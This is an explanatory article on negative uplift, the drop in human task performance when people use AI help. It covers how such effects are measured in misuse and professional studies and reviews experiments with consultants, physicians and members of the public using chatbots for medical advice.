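# Negative uplift: when AI help makes people do worse, and whether AI errors slow misuse

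## What negative uplift means and how it is measured

Negative uplift occurs when people do worse at a task with the help of an AI system than comparable people do without it. Suppose two hundred people take the same twenty-question test on tax law, and a randomly chosen hundred of them may use a chatbot. If the chatbot group averages eleven right answers and the other group averages thirteen, access to the chatbot lowered its users' scores by an average of two questions.

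Uplift is the change in a person's performance on a task that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated baseline. The word is common in AI safety, where researchers want to know whether a model would help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines "harmful capability uplift" as the extra ability to cause harm that a leading model gives a user beyond what conventional tools already allow. Other researchers measure the same quantity for programming, medicine and schoolwork. A fall in performance is undesirable in those fields, but it would be an accidental safeguard if it happened to people trying to cause harm.

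The baseline is the performance against which a study compares the AI users. It normally comes from a control group, which does the same task without the AI. A randomized controlled trial assigns people to the two groups by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some researchers instead use *baseline* to mean a measurement of the same people before they received the AI. That is a poor substitute for a control group, because people who take a similar test twice tend to improve with practice. Researchers can mistake that gain for an effect of the AI, or the gain can hide a loss.

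Control participants in misuse studies usually keep basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. This is sensible because a real attacker would have the internet too, but search engines now include AI answers in their results, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. This exposure to AI makes the two groups more alike and so shrinks the measured effect, whether it is a gain or a loss. Participants who are given the AI but ignore it also shrink the effect, because neither its errors nor its benefits reach them.

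### The difference and the ratio

Researchers commonly measure uplift as a difference (the score with AI minus the score without it) or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio for misuse studies: U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is the performance of people working alone. A ratio of 1 means no change, and anything below 1 is negative uplift. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways.

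The two measures can leave opposite impressions, as two invented tasks show:

| | Success alone | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 80% | 70% | −10 points | 0.88 |
| Hard task | 4% | 2% | −2 points | 0.50 |

Measured by the difference in success rates, the AI does five times as much harm on the routine task, where success falls from 80% to 70%, as on the hard task, where it falls from 4% to 2%. If a thousand people attempt each task, that means a hundred fewer successes on the routine task and twenty fewer on the hard one. Measured by the ratio, the harm is greater on the hard task, because the AI halves the chance of success. The ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. Failures rise by half on the routine task, from 20% to 30%, but barely change on the hard task, from 96% to 98%. Readers can calculate all of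 these figures from the success rates with and without AI, but not from the ratio alone.

The ratio stops being useful when the success rate without AI is near zero. If nobody succeeds alone and somebody succeeds with the AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has created an ability where there was none. A success rate near zero also hides negative uplift, because people who score zero alone cannot score lower with the AI. If almost the whole control group fails, the success rate can show almost no harm, however bad the AI's advice is. To detect harm, researchers would have to score partial progress, mistakes or wasted time.

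Sample size also biases trials towards finding gains, because trials designed to detect large gains will mostly miss modest losses. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold rise. That is a reasonable priority for safety testing. But if 10% of people succeed without AI, then by the usual approximation, detecting a rise to 50% takes about 28 people per group, while detecting a fall to 8% takes about 5,300.

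### Worse than alone, or only worse than the AI

"The AI made things worse" can describe different results. Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 alone and an AI scores 80 alone. If they score 50 together, the uplift is negative (U = 50/60 = 0.83). If they score 70, the person has gained (U = 70/60 = 1.17), although the AI would have done better alone. If they score 59 in a small, noisy study, we can't tell whether the AI helped, hurt or did nothing.

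To tell the first two results apart, an experiment needs a third group in which the AI works alone. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include one. Researchers can then also calculate the synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which compares the pair with the better of the two working alone. The pair that scored 70 has an uplift ratio of 1.17 and a synergy ratio of 0.88.

Averaged over many experiments, people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. The original covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, and most of the AI studied was older and non-generative. It expressed results as Hedges' g, the difference between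 two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but the combination fell short of the better performer, with g = −0.23. The update covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and finds the same pattern, with g = +0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better performer. If scores follow a bell curve, the updated figures mean that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, while the average combination does worse than about 64% of the better performer's results alone.

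So giving people AI does not usually cause negative uplift, and the −0.35 does not measure it. The two overlap only when the person is stronger than the AI. For example, a person who scores 80 alone and 70 with a weaker AI has done worse than they would have without help, and so has also fallen short of the better of the two working alone. It is hard to tell from an average how much of the shortfall comes from such cases. In the 2024 data, it came mainly from cases where the AI was stronger and people failed to make full use of it. In the newer studies, people gained by a wide margin where the AI was stronger but did not gain by such a margin where they were stronger themselves, so the cases where people are stronger are the natural place to look for negative uplift.

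Vaccaro and colleagues also attribute about 93% of the variation between results to real differences among the experiments, so AI could still hurt performance on many tasks even when the mean effect is positive. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers among them shrinks the −0.35 estimate to −0.20. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

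Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to do well. They recoded all 74 studies behind the 2024 paper and found that a typical one ran for a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. In the ten studies that did tell participants the correct answers, the combination roughly matched the better performer (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, which was associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. No study randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those ten may account for the difference. If feedback is the explanation, part of the measured shortfall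 arose because users could not find out when the AI was wrong, as is also the case for many people outside laboratories.

A null result is a finding of no statistically clear difference, and people often misread it as proof of no effect. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants learned with or without an AI assistant and then took a test unaided. The AI group scored 0.62 on average and the control group 0.65. The AI group's odds of a correct answer were 0.80 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.51, so the experiment could not rule out a serious loss or a useful gain. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set in advance a range of effects too small to matter and claim "no effect" only if the data place the true effect within that range.

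### Accuracy, time, confidence and later skill

Uplift can be positive on one outcome and negative on another in the same experiment, so a trial that measures only speed cannot detect a loss of accuracy. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the computations of 20 scientific papers and finished sooner with an AI agent. The study had no answer key for the reproductions, so it could not show whether the faster work was as accurate. The five researchers were also co-authors and knew what result the team hoped to find.

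Confidence needs to be measured separately from accuracy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with a language model outscored novices without one on computer-based biology questions and were more confident throughout. Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with the model were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. The model improved both their accuracy and the match between their confidence and accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right when they felt certain. On a test, such an error loses marks, but outside one, a person may act on the wrong answer without checking it.

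Studies can also measure people's skill once they no longer have the AI, because a person can do better on an exercise with AI help while learning less from it. A study that reports only one measure can therefore miss losses on the others.

The sign of uplift also depends on the combination of user, model and task. The same chatbot may help a beginner but distract an expert, or help with a summary but mislead on a calculation. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues list conditions that can change the result, including the user's practice with the model, the tools around it, the computing power it uses for each answer and any extra training for the task. A claim that a model has negative uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the users and the task. Likewise, the results of randomized trials such as Active Site's, which put novices to work in a biology laboratory, are specific to the novices,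 models and procedures tested.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which draws on a trial run of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favors recording in detail how an AI changes what people do, since regulators do not yet need a single go or no-go answer. Close observation is probably the best way to learn why a user followed bad advice. But it cannot by itself establish negative uplift, which requires a comparison with how similar people do without the AI.

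### The trouble with the word

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the term "uplift", mainly because it presupposes the direction of the effect. Access to AI may raise performance, lower it or leave it unchanged, but researchers who set out to measure "uplift" tend to expect improvement when they design, analyse and report a study. If a trial tests only whether the AI group did better, a real drop in performance is reported as "no significant uplift", just as a true absence of effect would be.

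Another objection in the guidelines is that organisations mean different things by the term. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied uplift studies to harmful use by bad actors, the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. The preferred term in the guidelines is "treatment effect", which is standard in medicine and economics for the change an intervention causes, in either direction. In those terms, negative uplift is a negative treatment effect of access to AI. The phrase "negative uplift" is awkward because "uplift" implies improvement, but it makes the possibility of harm explicit.

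### Errors and the people who accept them

Participants in studies of misuse are often novices, people with little or no training in the task. Novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. These studies call an error in a plan a critical failure if it would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Because public models refuse many dangerous requests, developers also run tests with a helpful-only model, a version with the refusals removed.

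The remaining terms describe how help goes wrong. A hallucination is a fabricated statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. A confident error is any wrong answer stated as confidently as a right one, whether the model made something up or made an arithmetic mistake. Overreliance is when a user accepts AI output that is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

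Overreliance on AI does not always lower a person's score. Someone who accepts a wrong answer loses no marks if she would have got the question wrong anyway. She loses a mark only when the AI's error replaces a right answer, and overall accuracy falls only when these losses outnumber the mistakes that the AI corrects.

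## When wrong advice outweighs right advice

Four quantities determine whether an AI's advice corrects more of a person's answers than it spoils:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy: the share of questions on which its advice is right
- *h*, the user's accuracy when she works alone
- *r*, the rate at which she accepts right advice
- *s*, the rate at which she accepts wrong advice

Suppose a user would get 70 of 100 questions right alone, the AI is right on 60, and her own accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. Of the 60 questions with right advice, she would get 42 right anyway, so the advice can help only on the other 18. If she accepts right advice 90% of the time, she corrects about 16 of them. Of the 40 questions with wrong advice, she would get 28 right alone. If she accepts wrong advice 80% of the time, she loses about 22 of those. She ends with about 64 right answers, six fewer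 than without the AI.

In general, the advice corrects a share a·r·(1 − h) of the answers and spoils a share (1 − a)·s·h, so:

change in accuracy = a·r·(1 − h) − (1 − a)·s·h

Questions on which she and the AI are both right or both wrong drop out, because following the advice there leaves her score where it was. Setting the two terms equal gives the break-even point. The advice harms her when:

a/(1 − a) < (s/r) · h/(1 − h)

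The left side is the AI's odds of being right. The right side is the user's own odds, multiplied by how readily she accepts wrong advice compared with right advice. In the example, the AI's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The user's odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and multiplying by 0.8/0.9 gives 2.07. Since 1.5 is less than 2.07, she does worse with the AI's advice.

If a user accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, her accuracy changes by r·(a − h), where r is her acceptance rate, a is the AI's accuracy and h is her own. Her accuracy moves part of the way towards the AI's, so it falls if the AI is less accurate than she is. A user who is more accurate than the AI can still gain, but only if she is more likely to accept its right advice than its wrong advice.

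### Three invented users

The three users in this table are invented. The columns for corrected and spoiled answers show the number of each per 100 questions, assuming the AI is right 60% of the time.

| User | h | r | s | Corrected | Spoiled | Net, a = 0.6 | Break-even a | Net, a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 43.2 | 7.2 | +36.0 | 20% | −4.5 |
| Intermediate | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 22.4 | −6.2 | 67% | −43.6 |
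| Expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 3.6 | +1.8 | 50% | −6.3 |

The novice follows wrong advice more often than the others, on 36 questions out of 100 if she accepts it as readily when her own answer was wrong as when it was right. But she would have missed about 29 of those 36 anyway, so the wrong advice lowers her score by only seven marks. The intermediate user follows wrong advice slightly less often, on 32 questions, but loses 22 marks. Novices have the least to lose because someone who scores 20% alone cannot lose more than 20 marks out of 100.

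The expert could lose far more, and she comes out ahead only because she rejects 90% of wrong suggestions. If she accepted 80% of them, as the intermediate user does, she would lose about 23 points. In this model, expertise protects people only if it helps them recognise wrong advice.

Novices also do worse with AI advice if the AI is bad enough. When it is right on only 15% of questions, the advice corrects 10.8 of the novice's wrong answers and turns 15.3 right ones wrong. Random guessing among five options gets 20%, so on a test of that kind the AI would have to be worse than chance to have this effect. A competent model is unlikely to do so badly across a broad exam, but it could on a set of questions where the popular answer is wrong.

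The formula also treats each question separately. In a long procedure, one bad step can ruin the rest, so a few spoiled answers may outweigh many corrected ones.

### Measuring the two rates

Much research on advice has measured only how far people follow it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The "weight of advice" is how far they move their answer towards the AI's on a scale. Somebody who first answers 40, is advised 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so they can't separate *r* from *s*.

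*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two separate measures of reliance. Participants answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The first corresponds to *r* in the formula and the second to 1 − *s*. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

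The measures leave out every case in which a person's first answer matched the AI's advice. If she answers "fake", the AI also suggests "fake", and she keeps her answer, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. They need the first answer because without it they might mistake agreement for reliance.

In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 online participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict. When these participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore accepted right and wrong advice at almost the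 same rate, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. That group accepted right advice more often (39%), did not clearly get better or worse at resisting wrong advice, and improved its accuracy from 53.9% to 56.3%.

The loss in the first group depended on which reviews the researchers chose. If the same people had kept the same habits with the AI at its normal 86% accuracy, they would have gained about nine points by the formula. Their habits might have changed, because people adjust to the quality of the advice, but a trial's result can still depend heavily on the mix of questions.

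Two studies of dermatologists use the same measures. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, before and after seeing an AI's rating. They made the AI wrong on five images. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 written questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with passages from its sources.

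The table compares the formula with all three experiments. The AI's accuracy with the physicians, the two values of *s* for doctors and the break-even points are calculated from the published results.

| Study | a | h | r | s | Break-even a | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 88% | 71% | 64% | 35% | 57% | +13.3 | +11.8 |
| Küper and colleagues | 79% | 64% | 10% | 14% | 72% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
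| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict only | 50% | 55.5% | 30% | 28% | 54% | −1.2 | −1.6 |

The formula predicts the right direction each time and comes within two points of the observed change. It also shows that the margin between helping and hurting can be narrow. The dermatologists in the lesion study gained about one point from an AI that was 79% accurate. If their habits had stayed the same, they would have started to do worse with the AI's help once its accuracy fell below roughly 72%.

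Those dermatologists were more likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice (14%) than to correct a wrong answer after right advice (10%). The scoring may explain part of this difference. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a doctor could lose a right answer by becoming unsure, but had to move clearly to the correct side to fix a wrong one. The larger problem was that they mostly ignored the AI. They kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 82 times.

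### When the user and the AI fail on the same questions

The formula assumes that users working alone are equally accurate on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. In both dermatology studies, doctors working alone were more accurate on the cases the AI got right. The published counts in the lesion study imply that they were right on 67% of those cases and 51% of the cases the AI got wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the figures were 73% and 52%.

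Some of this overlap probably comes from the material itself. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* that several image-recognition systems all misclassified the same skin images more often than chance would produce. Human diagnostic accuracy also fell sharply on those images, partly because of poor image quality. The lesion study is weaker evidence of a shared weakness, because the researchers picked the five misclassified images at random and might have drawn hard ones.

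To allow for overlap, let *c* be the share of questions that the user and the AI both get right, minus the share that they would both get right if their errors were unrelated. Each extra shared success removes one question that the advice could have corrected and one that it could have spoiled. The result is:

change in accuracy = a·r·(1 − h) − (1 − a)·s·h − (r − s)·c

Overlap therefore makes both effects smaller. If the user accepts right advice more often than wrong advice, overlap removes more corrections than errors, and the net result is worse. If the two rates are equal, overlap makes no difference. In the invented intermediate case, if the user already knows the answer to every question that the AI gets right, the AI can't correct any of her answers, but it can still mislead her on the ten other questions that she knows. Her loss grows from 6.2 points to 8.

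The effect was small among real doctors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the formula overshoots by 1.5 points, and overlap accounts for only 0.7 of them. The other 0.8 come from six cases in which a physician abandoned a right answer that the AI agreed with.

Like the formula, people can assume that AI advice is statistically independent of their own information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists made this assumption and also gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. If the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own information are not independent, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

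### What happens when the advice is wrong

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public datasets covering 1,074 people. He took the cases in which the AI was wrong, where its advice could only hurt, and compared people's accuracy before and after they saw that advice.

Two of the datasets share a design of 24 judgments, five of which came with wrong advice. In one, people without special training classified works of art, and the other is the lesion study by Küper and colleagues.

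| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Accuracy before wrong advice | .512 | .510 |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | .340 | .439 |
| Change (95% interval) | −.172 (−.202 to −.143) | −.071 (−.090 to −.053) |
| Relative AI reliance (r) | .306 | .100 |
| Relative self-reliance (1 − s) | .666 | .851 |

Both groups started at about 51% accuracy on these cases. The art participants lost a third of their accuracy and the dermatologists lost about a seventh. This fits the formula, in which the loss on a question with wrong advice is s·h, because the art participants gave up right answers more than twice as often. Liu treats the gap between the groups as descriptive only, since both the tasks and the people differed.

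These losses are on five of the 24 questions and do not amount to negative uplift on the whole task. Right advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about three points on the other 19 images, leaving them one point ahead overall. By the formula, the art participants would have done worse overall with advice only if they had got more than about 85% of the other 19 questions right without it, which is unlikely for people who got 51% on the five.

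The art data also show why telling people to distrust AI may not fix the problem. Participants who scored higher on the questions with wrong advice tended to score lower on the questions with right advice (correlation −0.42, interval −0.52 to −0.31). They differed mainly in how much advice they took, and less in how well they judged it. In the formula, a person who halves both *r* and *s* halves her gain or loss but leaves the ratio s/r unchanged, so the break-even point does not move. Being equally cautious about all advice can therefore shrink a loss but not turn it into a gain. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following advice too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

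One of the other three datasets comes from a chess experiment in which 100 people chose moves over 30 trials. The AI's accuracy changed after trial 20, dropping from 80% to 20% for one group. That group had been making good final choices 69.6% of the time. This fell to 20.8% over the next five trials, close to the AI's own accuracy, then rose to 32.8% over the last five. The quality of participants' unaided first choices did not collapse in the same way, so the damage came from the advice. Only about 8% of the participants whom Liu could assess individually got back to 90% of their earlier level. The partial recovery suggests that people accept less bad advice over time, but ten trials were not enough for most of them to get close to their earlier level.

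In the trip-planning dataset, 258 people worked on tasks of varying complexity. On cases with wrong advice, their average accuracy went from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it. Final accuracy on these cases ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, but most of the apparent harm came from the difficulty of the questions, since the accuracy of people's first answers had varied almost as widely.

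The last dataset, on logical reasoning, included a tutorial meant to improve people's judgment of their own ability. It did so for those who had misjudged themselves, but their accuracy when given wrong advice barely changed, falling by an estimated 1.4 points (interval −8.9 to +6.0).

Liu inspected these datasets while developing the method, so they are not an independent test of it. Five wrong suggestions per person are also too few to say much about any individual. But the before-and-after losses in the art and dermatology data are simple counts that depend little on the rest of his framework.

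### Why a trial can miss both effects

A trial that records only final scores measures the number of answers the advice corrected minus the number it spoiled. If the hypothetical intermediate user had an AI that was 67.5% accurate, its advice would correct 18 of her answers in every hundred and spoil 18 others. A trial of such users would produce a null result, even though the advice changed the outcome on more than a third of the questions.

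The same average can also come from different behaviour. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case with an AI that is right 70% of the time. People start at 50% accuracy, following half of its recommendations. One kind of explanation leads them to follow only 30%, and another leads them to follow 90%. Both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only correct recommendations. With the second, the few recommendations they reject are all correct, so they accept every one of the AI's errors. In a trial that compared only final scores, the two explanations would look equally good.

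This matters partly because the two kinds of change may not be equally important. If spoiling an answer does *k* times as much harm as correcting one does good, the right side of the break-even condition is multiplied by *k*. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues corrected 110 answers and spoiled 23, so they would be worse off on balance if *k* were above about 4.8. For the dermatologists in the lesion study, who corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82 by following the AI, the threshold is only 1.7.

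Researchers also need to know how people respond to right and wrong advice separately, or they can predict little about a weaker or stronger model from a result obtained with another. Chanda and colleagues want evaluations of medical AI to report results separately for cases where doctor and system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. This can leave little data. In their own study, only 48 of 736 decisions paired a right first answer with wrong advice, and the 95% interval for relative self-reliance runs from 51% to 78%.

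People who must answer before they see the advice may stick to that answer because they have committed to it, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. In many real settings nobody writes down an independent answer first, so measured values of *s* could be lower than those of a person who goes straight to a chatbot. People might also change their minds just because they see the question twice, but this seems to have been rare in the lesion study, where only nine of 5,352 answers changed between right and wrong in a direction that the AI's advice could not explain.

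Researchers can also separate the two effects with a control group, by comparing people with and without the AI on each question and then splitting the questions by whether the AI was right. If the AI gives everyone the same recommendation on a question, the only extra data they need is the AI's answers. This is harder with a chatbot, because people who word the same question differently may get different advice. Researchers then have to save every conversation and grade the advice each person got.

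## Tasks beyond the model's competence

The AI's accuracy, *a* in the formula, is an average over a set of questions. A model that is right 80% of the time overall may be right almost every time on one kind of task and almost never on another. A user who could tell these tasks apart would ignore the model on the ones it gets wrong, so having it would not make her do worse. Often she can't, because tasks that look equally hard to her may be easy for the model or far beyond it.

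### Why the boundary is hard to see

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) call this uneven boundary a "jagged technological frontier". Ethan Mollick, a co-author, compares it to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. He gives the example of writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly 50 words in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing from 2023, when the first results came out. GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count because it processed text in chunks called tokens, which do not line up with words.

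A model that can write a sonnet may fail to count to fifty, which people would not expect from their experience with other people. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judge, from what a model got right or wrong, where else it might succeed. These judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but they did not match the models' real strengths. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that the mismatch arises because models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work and correcting course, and so fail in ways that people do not.

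*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that a small change in a request's phrasing, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a confident error. It argues that a model with high average quality can still be hard to use productively if people can't find out where it is reliable.

A model's answers give little sign that a task is beyond its competence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared people with models on yes-or-no questions. People thought they were right 70% of the time, which was only about four points too high, and the confidence level they reported most often was 50%. Models with similar accuracy, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were far more overconfident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how models compare with people, cites similar research from 2024 in which models mostly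 reported 80% to 100% confidence regardless of their accuracy. Newer models may be better calibrated than these. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested tasks within and beyond the model's competence with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Every consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course of videos and documents on how to prompt it. To encourage effort, the firm passed the names of the top 20% to their supervisors and withheld a credit towards the annual bonus from the bottom 5%.

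About half of the consultants (385) worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts. Consultants without AI completed 82% of the tasks, while those with it completed 91% to 93% and worked about 25% faster. On a ten-point scale, the answers averaged 4.4 for the control group, 5.7 for the GPT-4 group and 5.9 for the group that also took the course. These are gains of 30% and 34%, though early accounts of the study and *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such trials, give 40%. Shoe design specialists who regraded the answers without knowing who had used AI found slightly larger gains.

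The other 373 consultants got a business case like those the firm uses in job interviews. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete by itself, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand when given the instructions and all the material.

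| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Uplift ratio U | | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The two AI groups together were right 19 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative drop of 23%. Because the researchers assigned access at random, this is a clear case of negative uplift. Participants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer and to take the full hour.

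The loss is large mainly because the consultants were good at the task. When the advice is wrong, the loss is s·h, and *h* here was 84%. The results imply that the consultants gave up about 16% of the answers they would have gotten right alone when they used GPT-4, and 29% after the course. These are minimum estimates, since GPT-4 may have given some consultants the right answer. The 29% is close to the 28% in the hotel-review experiment, where participants had less to lose because they were right only about half the time on their own.

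The group that took the course on prompting did slightly better on the shoe tasks than the group with GPT-4 alone, but about 11 points worse on the business case. The second gap could still be chance (p = 0.08). If it is real, the course may have made consultants more willing to hand work to the model, which helps only where the model is competent.

The AI groups' memos also read better, even when they were wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each memo for clarity and persuasiveness. In the control group, wrong memos averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. The researchers estimated that AI added about 1.4 to 1.8 points to a wrong memo, bringing it to roughly 7, above the average for a right memo written without AI. Only about 20 consultants in the control group got the case wrong, so the comparison is rough. But a manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued could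 easily have preferred the wrong ones.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues present the result as evidence that consultants could not tell where the model's competence ended. Their design tests this only indirectly, because no consultant worked on both the shoe tasks and the business case. The experiment shows that consultants with AI did worse on a task that the model got wrong. It leaves open whether someone who had just seen GPT-4 do well on 17 tasks would trust it more on the eighteenth, which is arguably the more important question for everyday work.

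### Right answers that did not reach the user

A model can also be capable of giving the right answer and still fail to help. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues studied members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and the researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. According to The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, participants were assigned to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

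The main figures come from a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026):

| | Chatbots alone | People using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure, which leaves open whether they did worse.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely and found that people often left out symptoms or described them wrongly. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes this partly to people not knowing which details the chatbot needed. A doctor would have asked for those details. When the chatbots were tested alone, the researchers could give them the whole scenario at once, so the chatbots never had to ask for anything missing.

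More information was lost when the chatbots replied. Their replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and users had to work out which to follow. Some misunderstood the advice or ignored it. If people gave the chatbot enough information 60% of the time, it then named the right condition 94.9% of the time, and people picked out the right suggestion 60% of the time, they would end up with the right condition in 0.6 × 0.949 × 0.6 = 34% of cases, about what the trial found. Both 60% figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out people who would have known the answer anyway, but it shows how two moderate losses can leave users far less accurate than the model.

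The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. One wrote of a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot told them to go to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room. This is hard to call user error, since nobody would expect the choice of phrase to matter. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, the researchers attributed about half of the mistakes to users.

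In the business case, by contrast, GPT-4 had all the material and still got the answer wrong. A more capable model might get it right, but it would not necessarily give good advice to a user who doesn't mention the stiff neck. In the formula, *a* should be the accuracy of the advice people receive, which for these chatbots was probably well below the 94.9% they scored alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

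Some medical failures come from the model itself. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have safely managed at home. The researchers used written cases, so no patient could have left out information. The size of the failure is in dispute. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose the cases also affects how often a model appears to fail.

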